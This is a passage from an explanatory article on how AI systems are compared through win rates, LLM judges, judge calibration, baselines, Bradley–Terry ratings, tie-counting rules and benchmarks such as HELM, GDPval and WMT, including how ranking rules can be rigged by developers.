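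Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring each response separately for tasks such as following instructions or giving correct answers. That makes sense when the judge has a clear standard to apply. When quality is harder to define, direct comparison is probably more useful, as long as the evaluator checks whether the winning response won only because it was longer or more confident.

Scoring each answer separately has biases too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's scores can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. The fake model used to cheat AlpacaEval also got 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer by itself.

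### Calibrating the judge

Sood proposes a way to use a cheap judge without taking its scores at face value. The method has four steps:

1. Run the cheap judge on every case and record a margin between the two answers. This can be the difference between two separate scores or a signed preference from a direct comparison.
2. Get verdicts from a more trusted judge on a small sample of the cases, with half credit for ties.
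3. Use that sample to fit a curve that shows how often an answer really wins at each margin.
4. Use the curve to turn every other margin into a probability of winning, and average the probabilities.

One curve Sood suggests is 1 / (1 + e^(−β*z*)), where *z* is the margin and β controls the curve's steepness. In Sood's data, with scores from 0 to 1, β was 4.26, so a lead of 0.05 means a 55% chance of really being better, and a lead of 0.5 means 89%. Suppose a system wins one case by 0.05 and loses another by 0.5. Its ordinary win rate is 50%, but its calibrated win rate is the average of 55% and 11%, or 33%. The narrow win counts for less because the cheap judge is often wrong about narrow wins.

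There is limited evidence that Sood's cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, orders answers well. The judge gave most answers the same score, but when it scored two answers differently, its ordering matched GPT-5's 73.6% of the time. That figure comes from 111,400 pairs built from 480 answers by one system. Almost all the pairs compare answers to different prompts, so the judge could do well just by recognising which prompts the system had handled badly.

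Sood's 49 same-prompt pairs are a better test, but so few of them had a winner that the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement with GPT-5 runs from 67% to 94%. The tie rate was higher for opponents more similar to the original system, rising from 10% for the deliberately unhelpful system to 60% for a system with a different prompt and 86% for a near-copy. Calibration can't break these ties, because the curve turns every margin of zero into 50%, whichever answer is better.

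Calibration can also fail if the judge favours one system's style, since the same margin then means different things for different systems. Sood suggests adding features such as length to the curve. But Landesberg added length to a similar calibration for five judges that scored each answer separately, and their agreement with the reference labels on which answer was better fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

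A simpler correction uses only the judge's error rate. Suppose there are no ties, and a human-labelled sample shows that the judge is right 80% of the time, whichever system deserves to win. If a system really wins 70% of cases, the judge will give it a win rate of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. The evaluator can work backwards from 62% to 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested a correction based on a small human-labelled sample, using votes from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models tested.

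## Choosing opponents and combining results into a ranking

Even with a perfect judge, a win rate depends on the opponent. In the running example, the order of A and B changes with the baseline:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | A |
| B | 75% | 50% | A |
| C | 80% | 100% | B |
| Z | 100% | 100% | tie |

A system compared with itself ties every case, which gives it 50%.

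A beats B on seven of the ten cases, so A leads when either of them is the baseline. C scores 60 on every case, so a system's win rate against C is the share of cases on which it scores more than 60. B does so on all ten cases and A on eight, so B leads when C is the baseline. Z scores 10 on every case, and A and B both beat it every time, so Z can't separate them.

### How baselines age

A fixed baseline becomes easier to beat as models improve. *HELM Instruct* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in 2022, as an example of AlpacaEval's baseline. AlpacaEval later switched to GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard's developers also replaced their baseline, a GPT-4 model from March 2023, with the stronger o3-mini for difficult prompts.

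Win rates measured against a new baseline aren't directly comparable with older ones. If an evaluator replaced Z with C, A's win rate would fall from 100% to 80%, even though A's answers hadn't changed. An evaluator who has kept the old systems' answers can compare them with the new baseline, but the new win rates can't be calculated from the published percentages alone.

A baseline can also start out too strong. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures the share on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, which left very little room to tell agents apart. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort.

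Finished human work is a useful baseline because a client who would have accepted the professional's work should usually accept work that is at least as good. As with GDPval, though, separate rates against people don't show which of two AI systems is better. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both have rates of about 21%, but they could have succeeded on the same projects or on completely different ones. The rates also don't show which system's work was better on the projects where both fell short.

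### Cycles

With three systems, it is possible for each to beat one rival and lose to the other. Suppose three new systems, P, Q and R, have these scores:

| Case | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |

P beats Q on cases 1 and 3, Q beats R on cases 1 and 2, and R beats P on cases 2 and 3. Each of these win rates is 67%, and no ranking of the three systems agrees with all of them. If P is the baseline, R comes first and Q last. If Q is the baseline, P comes first and R last. If R is the baseline, Q comes first and P last. An evaluator could therefore put any system first by choosing the baseline, although their mean scores are equal.

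The scores on each case put the systems in a clear order. The cycle appears only when the evaluator counts wins over several cases. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785, with voters in place of cases.

A judge comparing answers directly can also produce a cycle within one case. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of cycle among 20 models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. Their judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order, and they averaged the results.

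As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo gave inconsistent preferences among three models on about 8% of instructions when the models were similar in strength, and about 4% when they were very different. GPT-3.5 Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, however far apart the models were in strength. Much of the inconsistency came from order bias. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. But GPT-4 Turbo's preferences sometimes formed a cycle even when the order of the answers made no difference.

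Most of these inconsistencies disappeared in the averages. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of the 20 models. But when they ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models had the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of models kept their position between any two rankings.

Rankings can change in this way without any cycle. In the running example, A beats B and both beat C, but using C as the baseline puts B first. Xu and colleagues report a milder case, in which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level head to head, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o only 68%.

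Keeping the same position in 20 rankings is hard, since two nearly equal models can easily swap places. A single baseline still gave a reasonable overall order. After correction for length, AlpacaEval's ranking correlated at 0.950 with Chatbot Arena's. When Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other, the correlation rose only to 0.964.

Comparing every pair also takes much more work. With 20 models, it takes 190 pairings, compared with 19 for a single baseline. Xu and colleagues reduced the number of pairings by matching each new model with opponents close to its estimated strength. Placing a model on a leaderboard of 20 then takes five pairings instead of 19, with almost the same results.

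### Average win rate, average rank and the Borda count

Averaging win rates over a pool of opponents avoids having to choose one baseline. P, Q and R each have an average win rate of 50%, which seems fair because each beats one of the other two and loses to the other.

The average win rate is another way of expressing a system's average rank, as Shchur and colleagues prove. Suppose *M* systems answer a case. A system's rank on that case is:

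rank = 1 + number of systems that did better + ½ × number of systems that tied with it

The system has *M* − 1 rivals. Taking away those that did better, and half of those that tied, leaves its wins plus half its ties:

wins + ½ × ties = *M* − rank

Dividing by *M* − 1 gives the system's win rate on that case. Averaging over all cases gives:

average win rate = (*M* − average rank) / (*M* − 1)

In the running example, A ranks first on seven cases, ties with B for first on one (a rank of 1.5), and ranks third on two. Its average rank is (7 + 1.5 + 6) / 10 = 1.45, so its average win rate is (4 − 1.45) / 3 = 85%, the same as in the earlier table.

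Shchur and colleagues prefer win rates to average ranks because what counts as a good rank depends on the number of systems. An average rank of 3 is poor among four systems but excellent among 40. A win rate always lies between 0% and 100%, and it can also describe a single pair of systems.

*M* − rank is also a system's score in a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates. With four candidates, the first gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last none. If the ten cases are the voters, A gets 25.5 points out of a possible 30, or 85% again.

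This exact match requires both methods to give half credit for ties. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the win rate that gives full credit for ties, and states only that the two rankings agree when there are no ties.

### How the rival pool changes the order

Adding or removing one candidate can change the order of the others in a ranking by average win rate, as it can in a Borda count.

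Suppose the pool contains only A, B and C. A's average win rate is (75% + 80%) / 2, or 77.5%. B's is (25% + 100%) / 2, or 62.5%. Now add two more systems with the same scores as C:

| Pool | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 77.5% | 62.5% |
| A, B and three systems like C | 78.75% | 81.25% |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and A still beats B head to head. A gains 50 percentage points on B from their direct comparison, but that comparison counts only once. B gains 20 points on A from each system like C, so three of them put B ahead. Adding copies of Z would never change the order, because A and B both beat Z every time, but it would make A's lead look smaller.

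The same thing happened on a real leaderboard, HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford CRFM project that began in 2022. HELM ranked models by average win rate over 16 scenarios, each consisting of one or more datasets. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) analysed the results of 37 models. The top two, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the pool included a weaker model, Cohere Medium.

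Perlitz and colleagues explain the effect with a small example. One system scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tasks, and another scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second wins on two of the three. Then a weaker system joins with scores of 9, 9 and 9. The first system beats it on all three tasks, but the second beats it on only two, so both now have an average win rate of 67%. If another system with the same scores as the weaker one joins, the first system leads by 78% to 67%.

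This may happen often, because developers release models in several sizes. The small version tends to have the same strengths as the large one but do slightly worse at everything, so the large one beats it almost every time, while other models beat it only some of the time. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its best model.

The effect can be much smaller in a large and varied pool. When Shchur and colleagues left out one of their 21 forecasting models, the average win rate of another, Chronos-Bolt, rose from 67.0% to 68.1%. The models in their main comparison stayed in the same order.

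### Combining different kinds of cases

An evaluator also has to decide how much each case should count. In another example from Perlitz and colleagues, two models score 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1 on four datasets, so each wins two. If the evaluator combines the first two datasets into one scenario, the first model wins one scenario and loses two.

HELM combined 40 datasets into 16 scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues simulated different random choices of scenarios and found that a leading model and its runner-up changed places 22% of the time. When they counted every dataset separately, the figure fell to 14%. They also found that datasets in the same scenario didn't rank models more similarly than datasets in different scenarios did, which weakens the case for grouping them.

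Shchur and colleagues tested different weights on their 100 forecasting tasks. With equal weight for each task, a neural network called TFT had an average win rate of 51.4%, ahead of a combination of statistical models with 45.5%. When they grouped the tasks by time interval, such as hourly, daily or monthly, and gave each group equal weight, the statistical combination had 52.7% and TFT had 45.5%. The rest of the ranking changed little.

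Missing results can also distort a ranking. HELM's formula left out any scenario for which a model had no score. Suppose a model's win rates on three scenarios would be 90%, 90% and 0%, for an average of 60%. If its developer doesn't report the third result, the average becomes 90%, and the model passes a rival with 80% on all three. Shchur and colleagues face a similar problem when a model's training data includes part of a test. They replace the model's result on that task with Chronos-Bolt's result, so that every model has a result for every task.

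### Why HELM moved to mean scores

HELM's developers knew early on that win rates depend on the pool of models. In *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of the benchmark, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose the average win rate because scenarios used different metrics. The benchmark scored multiple-choice questions by accuracy, for example, and translations by overlap with a reference text. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning, but a win rate only requires that each metric rank the models. They acknowledged that the result couldn't be interpreted without knowing which other models were in the comparison.

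In March 2025, Stanford CRFM (2025) introduced HELM Capabilities, which ranks models by mean score instead of average win rate. It made the change because average win rate depends on which models are in the pool and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks. HELM Capabilities compared 22 models on five scenarios. If a model overtakes five closely grouped rivals on one scenario, its win rate rises by 5/21 on that scenario and by 1/21, or almost 5 percentage points, on average. Its mean score might rise by less than a tenth of a point.

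Averaging was also easier on the new leaderboard because four of the five scenarios already had scores between 0 and 1, and the team only had to rescale the fifth, which ran from 1 to 10. But scores with the same range can still vary by different amounts, and the scenarios with the largest gaps between models affect the mean most. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, mainly because of its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674, although it had the best score on two of the five scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash was not usually the best on the others.

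Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard from December 2025, also reports mean scores. The software has since gone into maintenance mode, according to the documentation for CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

### How hard each rule is to rig

Using the mean score removes any advantage from adding weak rivals, but it makes another kind of cheating easier. In May 2026, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that the model would get a perfect score on those datasets and that its other scores wouldn't change.

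They used two sets of results. One had 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The other had 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They took each model in turn as the cheater and compared four ways of ranking. The table shows the median number of datasets needed:

| Ranking rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
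| Median score | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model ranks first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets. Adding a model can't change the result between two others, but the rule can produce a cycle like the one among P, Q and R. Neither leaderboard had such a cycle at the top.

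The average win rate was the hardest to rig because it ignores the size of a win. A developer who wants to inflate a mean score can cheat on the datasets where the model has the most room to improve, and a rise from 30% to 100% on one of them makes up for several small deficits elsewhere. With the average win rate, beating a rival by 40 points counts the same as beating it by one, so the developer has to cheat on many more datasets.

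However, a typical model in these tests is far from first place. Strong models are most likely to benefit from cheating, and for them the differences between ranking methods are smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach the top under the mean score by cheating on five tasks or fewer. The figure was 0.49% for the average win rate and 0.33% for pairwise majority, so the average win rate was no longer the hardest to rig.

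Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, when models are ranked by average win rate, finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to cheat on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software found exact answers for both leaderboards.

The analysis also leaves out the trick of adding weak copies of a model, because it keeps the pool fixed. Copies are a bigger concern for benchmarks that accept submissions from anyone, while training on the test is a bigger concern for those with a fixed pool and public test questions. An evaluator who chooses the average win rate should therefore control which models enter the pool, for example by allowing only one model from each family.

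### Bradley–Terry ratings and Elo

An average win rate is easiest to interpret when every system meets every rival on the same cases. Public voting sites can't easily arrange this, because new models arrive all the time and visitors write their own prompts. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each system a single positive strength, *s*:

chance that *i* beats *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

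A system with three times its rival's strength should win 75% of their comparisons. Leaderboards usually put strengths on the Elo scale from chess, where a system's rating is 400 × log₁₀(*s*) plus a constant. The formula then becomes:

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + 10^((ratingⱼ − ratingᵢ) / 400))

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between the two systems' ratings. A 100-point lead gives 64%, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%.

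The formula also shows how much less informative a baseline becomes as models improve. Suppose one model is 100 points stronger than another. If the weaker model is level with the baseline, their win rates against it are 50% and 64%, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the weaker model is 600 points above the baseline, the win rates are 96.9% and 98.3%, a gap of just over one percentage point.

Elo's original method updates ratings after each game, though people often use "Elo" for any rating on this scale. Suppose two systems start at 1,000 points and each game can move a rating by up to 32. If the first system wins and then loses, it ends on 998.5, but if it loses and then wins, it ends on 1,001.5. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes over time, but a fixed model's strength doesn't change, so the order of its games shouldn't matter. *Ranking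 Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent rankings among the problems of using Elo for language models. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so it gives the same ratings whatever order they arrived in.

### Uneven schedules

The main advantage of a Bradley–Terry rating is that it accounts for each opponent's strength. Suppose F and G are equally good, and each wins 90% of its comparisons with a weak opponent and 10% of its comparisons with a strong one. F meets the weak opponent 90 times and the strong one 10 times, so it wins 81 + 1 = 82 of its 100 comparisons. G meets the weak opponent 10 times and the strong one 90 times, so it wins 9 + 9 = 18.

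F and G have raw win rates of 82% and 18%, but a Bradley–Terry model gives them the same strength. If the weak rival has a strength of 1, F and G both have 9, and the strong rival has 81. The model can compare F and G without direct matches between them because they have opponents in common. This matters on Chatbot Arena, where *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows that the number of comparisons differs between developers.

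An evaluator can also convert the ratings into a figure that is easier to understand. Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* describes a leaderboard of 27 models that uses a Bradley–Terry model extended to handle ties. The leaderboard reports each model's expected points if it met each of the other 26 once, with half a point for a tie. A model with 19.5 points would have an expected average win rate of 75%.

### One strength per system

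The model assumes that a single number describes how well a system does against every opponent. The running example breaks this assumption. If A, B and C are all compared on the same ten cases, the best fit gives C a strength of 1, B about 7.1 and A about 12.0. On the Elo scale, A is about 90 points ahead of B, and B is about 341 ahead of C.

| Comparison | Actual win rate | Bradley–Terry prediction |
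|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 63% |
| A against C | 80% | 92% |
| B against C | 100% | 88% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 12 percentage points, but the errors cancel, so each system's average is right. For example, A's predicted win rates of 63% and 92% average 77.5%, as do its actual win rates. A single strength per system can't represent the fact that A usually beats B but is more likely than B to lose to C. An evaluator can find such problems by publishing the table of pairwise win rates alongside the ratings.

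Z loses every case, so lowering its rating always improves the fit, and no finite rating is best. Evaluators can leave such a system out or add a small penalty for extreme ratings.

Predicted and actual averages match whenever the model is fitted as well as possible. Shchur and colleagues use this property to prove that Bradley–Terry ratings and average win rates put systems in the same order when every system meets every other on the same cases and ties count as half a win. If one system has a higher rating than another, the model predicts that it will win more than half of their meetings and do better against every rival they share. Its predicted average is therefore higher, and so is its actual average. With an uneven schedule, the two methods can give different orders, as they do for F and G.

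If the assumption of a single strength were exactly true, the stronger of two systems would have the higher expected win rate against every opponent, and no choice of baseline or pool could reverse their order. Otherwise, ratings depend on the pool, just as average win rates do. In the pool of A, B and C, A is rated above B, but adding two more systems like C puts B above A.

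## Four ways of counting ties

Most of the win rates in the last three sections give half a point for a tie. Evaluators also use three other rules, and with *n* cases the four are:

| Rule | Formula | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict win rate | wins / *n* | 7 / 10 = 70% |
| Half-credit win rate | (wins + ½ × ties) / *n* | 7.5 / 10 = 75% |
| Decisive win rate | wins / (wins + losses) | 7 / 9 = 77.8% |
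| At-least-as-good rate | (wins + ties) / *n* | 8 / 10 = 80% |

The figures come from the running example, where A beats B on seven cases, ties on one and loses on two. A's win rate varies by up to ten percentage points depending on how the single tie is counted.

Only the half-credit and decisive rates of two opponents always add up to 100%. The strict win rates of A and B (70% and 20%) add up to 90% because they leave out the tie, while their at-least-as-good rates (80% and 30%) add up to 110% because they count it twice.

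The decisive rate is never closer to 50% than the half-credit rate. Its distance from 50% is the half-credit rate's distance divided by the share of cases that had a winner. For A, that is 25 points divided by 0.9, or 27.8 points. The two rates can be very different when few cases have a winner, so a decisive rate should be reported with the tie rate. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) runs a leaderboard that shows the decisive rate for each pair of models and the number of decisive comparisons behind it. Readers can work out the wins and losses from these figures, but not the number of ties.

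### Right-or-wrong cases

Ties are most common when each answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose system J gets 92% of 1,000 questions right and system K gets 90%:

| | K right | K wrong |
|---|---|---|
| J right | 880 | 40 |
| J wrong | 20 | 60 |

J wins the 40 questions that only J got right and loses the 20 that only K got right. The other 940 are ties. The four rules give J these win rates:

- strict: 40 / 1,000 = 4%
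- half-credit: (40 + 470) / 1,000 = 51%
- decisive: 40 / 60 = 66.7%
- at least as good: 980 / 1,000 = 98%

All four figures are correct, and a developer could choose any of them for a headline. The 98% figure is the most misleading by itself, because K's at-least-as-good rate against J is 96%.

The half-credit rate of 51% is one point above even, which is half of J's two-point lead in accuracy. This always happens with right-or-wrong cases. Questions that both systems get right add the same amount to both accuracies, so they cancel out:

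accuracy of J − accuracy of K = (wins − losses) / *n*

The number of ties is *n* − wins − losses. Putting that into the half-credit formula gives:

half-credit win rate = (wins + ½ × (*n* − wins − losses)) / *n* = ½ + ½ × (wins − losses) / *n*

The last term is half the difference in accuracy, so:

half-credit win rate = ½ + ½ × (accuracy of J − accuracy of K)

A reader who knows only the two accuracies can therefore calculate the half-credit rate, but not the other three. Those also depend on how far the systems' mistakes overlap. Accuracies of 92% and 90% are compatible with all of these results:

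| Only J right | Only K right | Strict | Half-credit | Decisive | At least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 20 | 4% | 51% | 66.7% | 98% |
| 100 | 80 | 10% | 51% | 55.6% | 92% |

In the first row, K never correctly answers a question that J gets wrong. In the last row, the two systems never get the same question wrong.

The identity also means that a system's half-credit win rate, averaged over several rivals, is ½ plus half the gap between its accuracy and the rivals' average accuracy. The system with the highest accuracy therefore has the highest average win rate, whichever rivals are in the pool. In the last section, A and B could change places only because their scores had more than two possible values.

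*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ways of ranking 20 reasoning models on four sets of 30 olympiad-style maths problems. Each model tried each problem 80 times. Many of the ranking methods start from wins and ties counted as above, often with half credit for a tie. With all 80 attempts, between 19 and 34 of the other methods, depending on the problem set, put the models in the same order as average accuracy. The identity probably explains part of this agreement. The methods that differed most from average accuracy were a few voting rules and methods that gave harder problems more weight.

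### Where computed ties come from

A judge can call a tie, or an evaluator can record one when a judge's two verdicts contradict each other. When verdicts come from scores, a tie means that the two scores are equal. How often that happens depends on both the systems and how the evaluator measured them.

Coarse scales produce more ties than fine ones. If two systems' scores were independent and spread evenly over the scale, the systems would tie on 20% of cases with a five-point scale and 1% with a 100-point scale. Real graders tend to use a few favourite values, so a fine scale often produces about as many ties as a much coarser one.

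Easy questions also produce ties. J fails on 8% of questions and K on 10%, so at most 18% of questions can have a winner and at least 82% must be ties. If they failed on only 1% and 2%, at least 97% would be ties.

The strict rule can give a low win rate to a perfect score on an easy task. On the biomedical task that Yu and colleagues left out of their win rates, each of the five entries with a perfect score beat two rivals and tied with the other four. Each would therefore have had a win rate of 33% under the strict rule, 67% under the half-credit rule, and 100% under the decisive and at-least-as-good rules.

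The same study tested CAR, an AI system for proposing research ideas. Rounding the scores to three decimals made few ties, with 4 among the 168 pairs of scores on eight machine-learning tasks and 6 among the 189 pairs on nine biomedical tasks.

Even four ties were enough to change the order on the machine-learning tasks. Each system had 48 comparisons there, and the published scores give these results for the leading four:

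| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Strict | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 36 | 1 | 11 | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| autoresearch | 28 | 0 | 20 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 28 | 0 | 20 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 27 | 3 | 18 | 56.2% | 59.4% |

CAR ranks first under both the strict rule that Yu and colleagues used and a rule that gives half credit for ties. The AI Scientist-v2 ranks fourth under the strict rule but would rank second with half credit. On the biomedical tasks, three entries share a strict win rate of 40.7%, and half credit would change their rates to 44.4%, 41.7% and 40.7%.

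Two of The AI Scientist-v2's three ties came on a task where it and two other systems all had an improvement of 0.000 over the starting code. The benchmark records any negative improvement as zero, so a system that makes the code worse ties with one that achieves nothing. It's debatable whether such a tie deserves half a point.

### Wins and ties in GDPval

GDPval is the best-known benchmark whose headline win rate counts ties as wins. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, four in retail trade and five in every other sector, for a total of 44.

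Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on real work, such as legal briefs, engineering drawings and nursing care plans. The published results use 220 of them. Each model produced three pieces of work per task, and three graders from the same occupation compared each piece with the human expert's. That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model.

According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the graders classified the AI's work as "better", "as good as" or "worse than" the professional's. They didn't know which was which, although Patwardhan and colleagues admit that style could reveal a model's identity. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name.

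Agreement between graders was 71%, where identical verdicts scored 1, a tie against a win or a loss scored ½, and a win against a loss scored 0. Because of the half credit, 71% isn't the share of identical verdicts.

The headline figure is the share of "wins or ties". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) also gives the share of clear wins, and the rest of this table follows from those two figures:

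| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Half-credit | Decisive | At least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.2% | 36.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.1% | 69.8% | 74.1% |

The rate of wins or ties rose by 32.1 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and more than half of that rise, 17.8 points, came from ties. The rule for counting ties also affects the gap between the two GPT-5.2 models. Pro leads Thinking by 3.2 points on wins or ties, but by 10.2 points on clear wins.

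OpenAI also lists a third set of figures, 37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6% for the three models, under the label "no ties", which it doesn't define. These figures are closer to the half-credit rates than to the decisive rates, so the graders may have had to pick a winner every time. If so, they split the comparisons otherwise rated as ties almost evenly between the model and the professional.

When ties count as full wins, a model that matches the professionals scores above 50%. If a model and a professional win equally often and tie 21.1% of the time, each has an at-least-as-good rate of 60.6%. A model with the same tie rate and an at-least-as-good rate of 55% would win about 34% of comparisons and lose 45%. Yet a 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues describes several models as above the "50% parity line", with the best at roughly 74% wins plus ties. GPT-5.2 Thinking is past parity by any of the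 rules that compare wins with losses, but the professionals' work was still at least as good as the model's in 50.2% of comparisons.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, GPT-5.5 Pro 82.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, without separating wins from ties. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, but its half-credit rate could be anywhere from 42.5%, if it never won outright, to 84.9%, if it never tied. The figures also don't show whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Pro won outright more often.

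Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, charts GDPval win rates by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, adapted the GDPval tasks and reports Elo points instead. In its version, GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Astra's expected win rate against Sol is about 44%, counting ties as half a win.

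### Choosing between a model and a professional

An employer deciding whether to give a task to a model or a professional could use any of the four rules, depending on what the decision involves:

| What the employer wants to know | Rule | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the model's work be an improvement? | Strict | 49.8% |
| If a coin toss settled the ties, how often would the model's work come out ahead? | Half-credit | 60.4% |
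| When a grader sees a difference, how often does it favour the model? | Decisive | 63.1% |
| How often would using the model involve no loss of quality? | At least as good | 70.9% |

If the model is much cheaper, the at-least-as-good rate is probably the most useful, since equal work at a lower price is a gain. The Remote Labor Index counts successes this way. If switching to the model would be expensive or disruptive, equal work doesn't justify it, so the strict rate is more relevant. The half-credit rate suits an employer who would pay the same for either. The decisive rate is the least useful for this decision because it doesn't show how often the choice would matter.

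Patwardhan and colleagues' cost estimates show how much money can depend on the rule. In one of their scenarios, a professional reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch if the work isn't good enough:

expected cost = model's cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × professional's cost

Here *w* is the model's win rate. On average, the professional's work cost $361 and the review $86, while GPT-5's own cost was less than a dollar. If GPT-5.2 Thinking's work takes as long to review as GPT-5's and its own cost is negligible, a task costs about $191 when the employer accepts ties (*w* = 70.9%) and about $267 when the employer accepts only clear wins (*w* = 49.8%).

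Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as how often graders rate the model's work better than the professional's. But the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is much closer to its rate of wins or ties (38.8%) than to its rate of clear wins (35.5%).

Both estimates for GPT-5.2 Thinking are probably too low. Models did worse on longer tasks, so the tasks the professional has to redo are likely to cost more than average. The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes the reviewer misses.

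A loss doesn't always mean the work is unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so if that sample was typical, only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. An employer who only needs acceptable work would learn more from that figure than from any of the four win rates.

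### How WMT changed its rule

Annotators in the WMT machine-translation campaigns ranked several translations of the same sentence and could give two of them the same rank, so the organisers had to choose a rule for ties. Until 2011, they scored a system by the at-least-as-good rate, which is how often annotators ranked it better than or equal to another system.

The 2011 critique by Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues showed that this rule could decide which system came out ahead. For their two English-to-Czech systems, the half-credit and decisive rates follow from the other two:

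| Rule | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Half-credit | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| Decisive | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| At least as good | 65.6% | 62.1% |

The first system tied in 20.6% of its comparisons and the second in 12.7%, so the first gained more from full credit for ties and lost more from no credit. The two systems had nearly equal win rates under the half-credit and decisive rules.

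Counting a tie as a full win rewards a system for resembling its rivals. Suppose several research groups build their systems on the same software, and these systems often produce identical translations. Each system gets full credit whenever it ties with another, even if the translation is bad. A system built differently ties less often and has to earn more of its credit by winning.

In 2012, the WMT organisers switched to the decisive rate, which is a system's wins divided by its wins plus losses. In 2013, they calculated that rate against each opponent and averaged the results, so that a system no longer gained from meeting weak opponents more often.

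### Win ratio, win odds and net benefit

Medical statisticians have had a similar argument about ties. In a trial of a heart drug, for example, they may compare pairs of patients first on survival and then, if that doesn't separate them, on hospital admissions. Many pairs are still tied at the end. Three common measures summarise the results:

- win ratio = wins / losses
- win odds = (wins + ½ × ties) / (losses + ½ × ties)
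- net benefit = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

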